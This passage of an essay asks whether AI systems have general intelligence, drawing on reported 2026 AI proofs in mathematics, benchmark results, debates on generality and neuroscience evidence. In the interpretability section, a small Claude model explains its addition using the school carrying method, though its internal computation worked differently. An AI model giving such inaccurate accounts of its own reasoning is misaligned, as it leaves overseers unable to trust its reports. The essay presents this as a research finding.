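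Shalyt, Regev and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Follow in Einstein's Footsteps?*, sort discoveries in physics into new solutions, new equations and new mathematical frameworks, such as calculus. They found AI examples of the first two, but in July 2026 they put a question mark beside the third. They think AI systems mainly lack the ability to ask the right questions and to invent principles that guide a new theory before there are experiments to test it.

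The physicist Venkatesa Chandrasekaran has since worked with GPT-6 Astra on a possible theory of quantum gravity, which would combine Einstein's theory of gravity with quantum physics. IO+'s *Three major breakthroughs that AI helped make possible* (2026) reports that he published an 83-page paper in November after using about 400 million word-pieces. The theory gives finite answers to calculations that normally produce infinities, and recovers Einstein's equations at low energies. Other physicists have had mixed reactions, and one called it a publicity stunt. Even if the theory is right, someone would have to read through the long exchange to find out whether Chandrasekaran or the model had the main idea.

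## AI systems that proved open mathematical problems in 2026

AI systems produced many mathematical proofs in 2026. Proofs are relatively easy to judge because a computer can check them line by line. On 6 October, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased language model, with solutions or progress on 372 open problems. Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) reports that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt. The average result took about three hours of computing.

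About 42 percent of the main results came with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the day after the release because of a sign error, and it also revised 14 others, according to an earlier Infobae article, *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026).

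Luck can't explain OpenAI's results, though it might explain one successful scholar among thousands. If the model had one chance in 10,000 of solving each problem, like the scholars in the earlier example, we would expect 0.4 successes in 4,000 attempts, but it solved or made progress on roughly one in eleven.

Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, thinks OpenAI should also publish the thousands of problems that the model did not solve. If most of them came from a few fields, the model's ability would be narrower than the number of problems it solved suggests.

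### A proof of the Unique Games Conjecture

One of the manuscripts proves the Unique Games Conjecture, which the computer scientist Subhash Khot proposed in 2002. The conjecture is about puzzles with many dials, each with p positions, and a long list of rules about pairs of dials. One rule might put dial A 2 positions ahead of dial B. Rules can conflict. If A is 2 ahead of B and B is 1 ahead of C, then A is 3 ahead of C, so on dials with five positions a third rule that puts A 4 ahead of C must fail. The aim is to satisfy as many rules as possible.

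If all the rules are compatible, this is easy. You can set one dial anywhere, use the rules to set its neighbours, and carry on from there. But if 1 percent of the rules are wrong and nobody knows which, a chain of 100 rules has a 37 percent chance of containing no wrong rule, and a chain of 500 has less than a 1 percent chance. The conjecture is that, if p is large enough, finding a setting that satisfies even 1 percent of the rules is NP-hard, even when some setting satisfies 99 percent of them. NP-hard means that an efficient method for this problem would also solve thousands of others that researchers believe have no efficient solution.

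The conjecture matters because it settles how well computers can do on many practical problems. For example, suppose a museum wants to post as few guards as possible at the ends of its corridors, so that every corridor has at least one. A simple method is to pick any unguarded corridor, post guards at both ends, and repeat. This never uses more than twice the smallest number, because any solution needs at least one guard from each pair. Khot and Oded Regev had shown that, if the conjecture is true, no efficient method can guarantee using at most 1.99 times the smallest number, unless all those other hard problems are also easy.

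Experts had long disagreed about whether the conjecture was true. *New series of proofs toward proving the Unique Games Conjecture* (2018) describes four papers that got halfway to a proof and won over Boaz Barak, one of the conjecture's leading doubters. The papers dealt with puzzles in which about half of the rules can be satisfied at once, rather than the 99 percent in the conjecture.

To prove a problem NP-hard, a mathematician shows how to translate another hard problem into it. Here the translation replaces each unknown in the other problem with a large group of dials meant to encode its value. The rules must test the encoding by comparing only two dials at a time. A valid encoding should pass almost every test, while dials that encode nothing should fail almost every one.

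Earlier attempts relied on two codes, the long code and the Hadamard code, and got stuck with both. The long code records the answer to every possible yes-or-no question about a message. A 3-bit message has 256 such questions, and a 10-bit message has 2^1,024, a number with 309 digits. The Hadamard code records only whether each subset of the bits contains an odd number of 1s, so it needs 8 entries for 3 bits and 1,024 for 10.

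Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist at the University of Texas at Austin, had worked on the conjecture since about 2009. Her husband, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, reported in his October post *The Mathocalypse* that she thinks the proof invents a completely new construction. Aaronson (2026) describes it in *More podcasts, conversations, talks* as a tree-based code, and Moshkovitz thinks of it as "Hadamard with a noise test". A noise test generally compares the answers to two questions that differ only slightly. Experts on the conjecture already knew both the Hadamard code and such tests, so the construction may be new in roughly the way that Newton's version of Wallis's areas was new.

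Some mathematicians saw less originality in an earlier result, an OpenAI model's disproof in May 2026 of a conjecture of Paul Erdős about distances between points. According to an Ars Technica article reposted by SoylentNews (2026), the model cleverly combined existing ideas but introduced no new technique. The code in the October proof is harder to describe as only a combination of existing ideas.

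### What somebody could write down

A finished proof is completely explicit, but the technique that found it may not be. Newton's letter included his guesses and checks, but OpenAI, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* (2026), released summaries of only some of its model's reasoning. OpenAI prompted the model to solve the problem fully even if it was "open", an instruction that would not help a human mathematician much.

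The proofs can be hard for people to use. In a post collected by Planet Musings (2026), the physicist Matt Strassler calls recent advances in AI historic but complains that most of the October papers are so long and difficult that they seem useless. Moshkovitz studied the Unique Games proof for weeks with Khot and other experts, with help from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. She then gave a three-hour lecture that still didn't reach the analysis of why false encodings fail.

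In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's Claude. The hypothesis is a conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?* (2026) reports that people soon cut the Lean version of the proof to 300,000 lines, and then to 76,000, while leading mathematicians were only beginning to understand the argument.

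The method of training such models is much easier to state. A program gives the network some text, compares its prediction of the next word-piece with the real one, and adjusts every parameter slightly to reduce the error, repeating this billions of times. In a later stage, the network attempts problems, and the program makes whatever led to correct solutions more likely. The programmer Andrej Karpathy's nanoGPT, from 2022, defines and trains a copy of the smallest version of GPT-2 in about 600 lines of code, or about 12 printed pages, not counting a standard software library. The result is 124 million parameters, which would fill 248,000 pages at 500 numbers to a page. Today's leading models are far larger, and their developers keep many details of the training secret.

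The learning method is explicit, but nobody can read a theorem-proving technique in the numbers it produces. Researchers have worked out small parts of what these numbers do. In March 2025 Anthropic published *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, which examined how a small Claude model adds 36 and 59. The researchers built a simplified copy of the network with components they could label, traced which components affected the answer, and checked some of the links by switching components off in the real model.

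The researchers found two parallel paths. One estimated the size of the sum. The other worked out its last digit, using a component that responds when a number ending in 6 is added to one ending in 9. If the first path narrows the sum to between 88 and 97, and the second shows that it ends in 5, the sum must be 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the method taught in schools, which is to add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, and add the tens.

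The model learned to add and to explain addition separately. It learned to explain addition from text by people who use the school method, but it had to find its own way to add within a single pass through the network. The component for adding 6 and 9 was also active when the model had to work out a journal article's year from its volume number, a task that requires addition but wasn't written as a sum. Part of the procedure was therefore fairly general, though the model's explanation didn't mention it.

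This evidence covers one sum in one small model, and the researchers said their method gave satisfying results for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The proofs of 2026 also involved hours of written reasoning. A model that writes out each carried digit is using the school method, at least in part, because the digits it has written become input for the next step. But the written steps don't show why the model produced one step rather than another.

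Komponisto allowed that Newton might have had no conscious access to his technique, and there is experimental evidence that people can miss the source of their own ideas. In 1931 the psychologist Norman Maier asked people to tie together two cords that hung from a ceiling, too far apart for anyone to hold one and reach the other. One solution is to attach a weight to one cord and swing it. When people were stuck, Maier brushed against a cord as if by accident and set it swinging. Many then solved the problem in less than a minute, but most did not mention the swinging cord when they explained how, and one said he had thought of monkeys swinging through trees.

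Newton's account of the binomial series is more reliable than this, but it mostly leaves out why he chose each step. The interviewer Dwarkesh Patel makes a similar point about science in *Terence Tao* (2026). Copernicus's theory at first predicted the planets' positions less accurately than the ancient one, and Patel attributes the survival of such theories to judgement and heuristics that nobody can yet articulate. Researchers can at least record every number a language model computes and repeat the experiment as often as they like, which they could never do with Newton.

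OpenAI can also copy those numbers exactly to any suitable computer, so the ability can be moved between machines. But people mostly receive the results. In November the startup Physical Superintelligence, using an internal Claude model, proved a conjecture by Aaronson and Andris Ambainis about the limits of quantum computers. Four researchers soon wrote an exposition that Aaronson calls beautiful. Other people can now learn the proof, and perhaps reuse its ideas, but that won't give them the model's ability to find new proofs.

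### One model in many fields

OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* (2026) describes results that a single model, an early version of Astra, found in August. They include work on high-dimensional geometry, group theory, quantum complexity and cryptography. The computing for all ten would have cost about $2,000 at the prices of another OpenAI model. The model that produced the May result was not specialised in mathematics, according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem* (2026).

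The problem is to arrange points on a flat surface so that as many pairs as possible are exactly one unit apart. A square grid gives about two such pairs per point. In 1946 Erdős found a grid that does slightly better and conjectured that nobody could improve on it much. OpenAI's model found an arrangement in which the number of pairs per point grows by roughly 1 percent each time the number of points doubles. A million times as many points, or about 20 doublings, therefore gives about 22 percent more pairs per point.

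The arrangement came from algebraic number theory, which few people would have expected to help with a question about points on paper. The mathematician Will Sawin explains that the obvious approach, taking bigger and bigger pieces of one number system, only leads back to Erdős's result. The model kept the scale fixed and moved to richer number systems. In The Decoder's *The first AI proof worthy of math's top journal landed* (2026), another mathematician, Thomas Bloom, explains that no human had done this because it required spending a long time on the problem, betting that Erdős was wrong, trying to extend his construction to other number systems, and knowing a specialised branch of number theory well. Bloom credits the model with "superhuman levels of patience" and familiarity with a vast range of methods.

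Bloom's explanation is close to komponisto's account of high IQ as fast processing and plenty of memory. If Bloom is right, the model may have used the same sort of technique as human mathematicians and benefited mainly from more time and knowledge. His explanation is less convincing for the Unique Games proof, because experts who already knew the earlier codes had worked on the problem for years.

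These problems are all mathematical, and tests in unrelated subjects would be better evidence of generality. Researchers have looked for a general factor in language models much as Spearman did in people. David Ilić reported in 2023 that one factor accounted for 85 percent of the differences in scores among 1,232 models. In 2024 Yangjun Ruan, Chris Maddison and Tatsunori Hashimoto found that a single component accounted for about 80 percent of the variation among about 80 models. Ryan Burnell and colleagues had found three factors, for reasoning, comprehension and predicting text, in the scores of 29 models on 27 tasks.

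The first two figures are much higher than the 40 to 60 percent typical of human intelligence tests, but they don't show that language models have a more general technique than people. The models in these studies ranged from tiny to enormous. Suppose half of them are small and average 20 points on each of two tests, while the other half are large and average 80. Within each half, scores vary by about 5 points, and a model's results on the two tests are unrelated. Across all the models, the correlation between the two tests would still be 0.97. A general factor would appear in the same way if researchers tested five-year-olds together with adults.

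Developers also work on many skills at once, because customers want them all. A company might train its model on separate sets of law and programming examples, and the two scores would rise together without either skill helping the other. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to train a model on one subject and measure how its scores on the others changed.

### Very good at proofs, worse at paid work

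Recent models are also much better at some tasks than others. In September 2026, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent on Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a set of extremely difficult mathematical problems. In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported that Astra scored about 21 percent on the Remote Labor Index. The index measures how often a model's work on real freelance projects, such as architectural drawings and animated videos, is at least as good as the work a professional was paid for.

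FrontierMath marks each answer right or wrong, while the other test compares each result with the work of a specialist in that kind of project. No single person could match all those specialists, and most mathematicians would probably score well below 21 percent. The gap between the two percentages therefore shows that a system can be excellent at proofs without being equally good at other work, but it doesn't show that Astra is less general than a human.

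Feedback probably explains part of the gap. A program can check a model's proof within minutes, which makes practice easy. Mowshowitz writes that the October model spent much of its effort checking its own work. There is no comparable test for an animated video. Newton had a similar advantage because he could check his series.

In October 2025 the best system scored 2.5 percent on the Remote Labor Index, and by November 2026 Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 41.3 percent. The improvement came with new models and more training, so it is better evidence for a general learning method than for a general technique in any one model.

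### Whether intelligence has a single scale

Chilson and Schwitzgebel think this kind of unevenness is normal. They call AI "strange intelligence" because it combines abilities and failures in ways that seldom occur together in people. They also object to a single score for intelligence. For example, suppose Astra scores 98 in mathematics and 21 in freelance work, and a small team of freelancers scores 5 and 70. If both tests count equally, Astra is ahead by 59.5 to 37.5. If freelance work counts for 80 percent, the team is ahead by 57 to 36.4. Anyone comparing their intelligence this way has to choose the weights first.

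They also warn against drawing conclusions from one striking result. An image program that mistakes a strawberry for a toy poodle may be responding consistently to features that people can't see. People have similar blind spots, such as optical illusions, and nobody takes these as proof that humans lack general intelligence. Successes can mislead too, because a machine with a high IQ score may not have the other abilities that usually accompany that score in a person.

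*We're Not Platonists, We've Just Learned The Bitter Lesson* had already suggested a reply in 2023. There may be no answer to whether Einstein was more intelligent than Beethoven, but Einstein was certainly more intelligent than a toddler. He was better at nearly everything, so it doesn't matter how the abilities are weighted. Comparisons between two versions of a language model are often like the comparison with the toddler. The objection is therefore serious when comparing AI systems with people, whose strengths differ, and less so when measuring progress from one model to the next.

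Chilson and Schwitzgebel's argument barely weakens komponisto's claim of generality, which requires one process that can produce very different achievements, not a single scale. Such a process could easily leave a system much better at some tasks than others, since subjects differ in how much there is to learn from and how quickly mistakes become obvious.

### The case for specialists

Goldfeder and colleagues go further and argue that human intelligence isn't general at all. One of their examples is Magnus Carlsen, perhaps the best human chess player ever. An ordinary computer can easily beat him, so they conclude that he is good at chess only by human standards. People don't notice how bad they are at tasks like chess because they compare themselves with each other. After 2026, someone could argue that human mathematicians, too, are good only by human standards.

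They think the same AI system should not both predict protein shapes and fold laundry. A system has limited computing power and limited room for what it learns, so using either on laundry leaves less for proteins. Training on one task can also worsen performance on the other. Their main example is AlphaFold, which Google DeepMind built to predict protein shapes and which did so far better than earlier programs. They add that many large language models send different inputs to different groups of parameters, so even a system that seems general is partly a collection of specialized parts.

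But the result in May is a good counterexample. A program trained only on plane geometry would not have learned the number theory that solved the problem. The more subjects a system learns, the more such connections it can find between them. A general system can also use a specialized one. For example, a language model connected to AlphaFold could use it to predict the shape of a protein, as a biologist would, without learning to predict shapes itself.

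Goldfeder and colleagues disagree with komponisto partly over the word "general". They want AI systems that can quickly learn any useful task, and they propose to measure intelligence by the speed of this learning. They refuse to call it general because it would still cover only a tiny fraction of all possible tasks, but komponisto would probably have been satisfied with a technique for learning anything useful. Their substantive disagreement with him is over whether a single design would be enough. They expect the best systems to combine several kinds of model, citing the brain as one reason.

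### Whether the brain has one learning method

*The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine* (2015), a LessWrong article, argues that people learn almost all their mental abilities through the same general machinery. On this view, a baby starts with a learning method, a system of rewards, a rough layout of the brain and a few simple reflexes. The opposing view is that evolution supplied many specialised programs, such as those for recognising faces and choosing mates.

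Experiments on ferrets are among the best evidence for a single method. In 2000 Jitendra Sharma, Alessandra Angelucci and Mriganka Sur reported that they had redirected nerves from the eyes of newborn ferrets to the part of the brain that normally handles sound. As the animals grew up, cells there began to respond to lines at particular angles, as cells in the visual cortex do. In a companion study, researchers rewired only one side of the brain and used the normal side to teach the ferrets to go to one spout when they saw a light and to another when they heard a sound. When a light appeared where only the rewired side could detect it, the ferrets usually went to the spout for lights. They could apparently see with their auditory cortex, though less sharply than usual.

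Blind people provide similar evidence. Some find their way by clicking their tongues and listening to the echoes, and brain scans by Lore Thaler and colleagues in 2011 showed that two such people used their visual cortex to process the echoes. A scan alone can't show that this activity is necessary. But in 2000 doctors described a woman, blind from birth, who had read braille for most of her life. After strokes damaged her visual cortex on both sides, she could still feel the dots but could no longer read them.

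Face blindness seems to be evidence that the brain doesn't have a single method for learning to tell things apart. If it did, people who are bad at recognising faces should also be bad at recognising other similar things. Brad Duchaine and colleagues taught Edward, a man who had been face-blind all his life, to distinguish "greebles", invented creatures that differ only in small details. He learned as well as other people. Lack of practice can't explain his difficulty with faces, because he had seen them every day for more than fifty years.

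Cases in which an adult loses one ability after a stroke are weaker evidence. Some strokes destroy the ability to read but leave speech and even writing intact. Writing is only about 5,000 years old, too recent for evolution to have built a reading program. A part of the brain can therefore become specialised through learning, and a stroke can then destroy it. Faces may work in a similar way. In 2017 Michael Arcaro, Margaret Livingstone and colleagues reported that monkeys who never saw a face, because the people raising them wore masks, did not develop the usual brain areas for faces, although their areas for other things were normal.

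Edward's case is harder to explain this way, because something went wrong before he could learn. Perhaps the general method needs a little built-in help, such as a tendency in babies to look at faces, and some people are born without it. The ferrets don't rule this out, because sight and hearing both involve finding patterns in sensory signals. An area that can learn one might well learn the other without being able to learn language or long-term planning.

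Genes also can't specify each connection in the brain separately. The human genome contains about 3 billion pairs of chemical letters, or 6 billion bits, while the brain has at least 100 trillion synapses, so each bit would have to account for more than 16,000 synapses. Most of the detail must therefore come from simple rules of growth and from learning. This makes a general learning method more plausible, but 6 billion bits is still 750 megabytes, which leaves plenty of room for specialised programs. Even the LessWrong article, which argues for a single method, predicts that any practical version will be too complicated for a few lines of mathematics.
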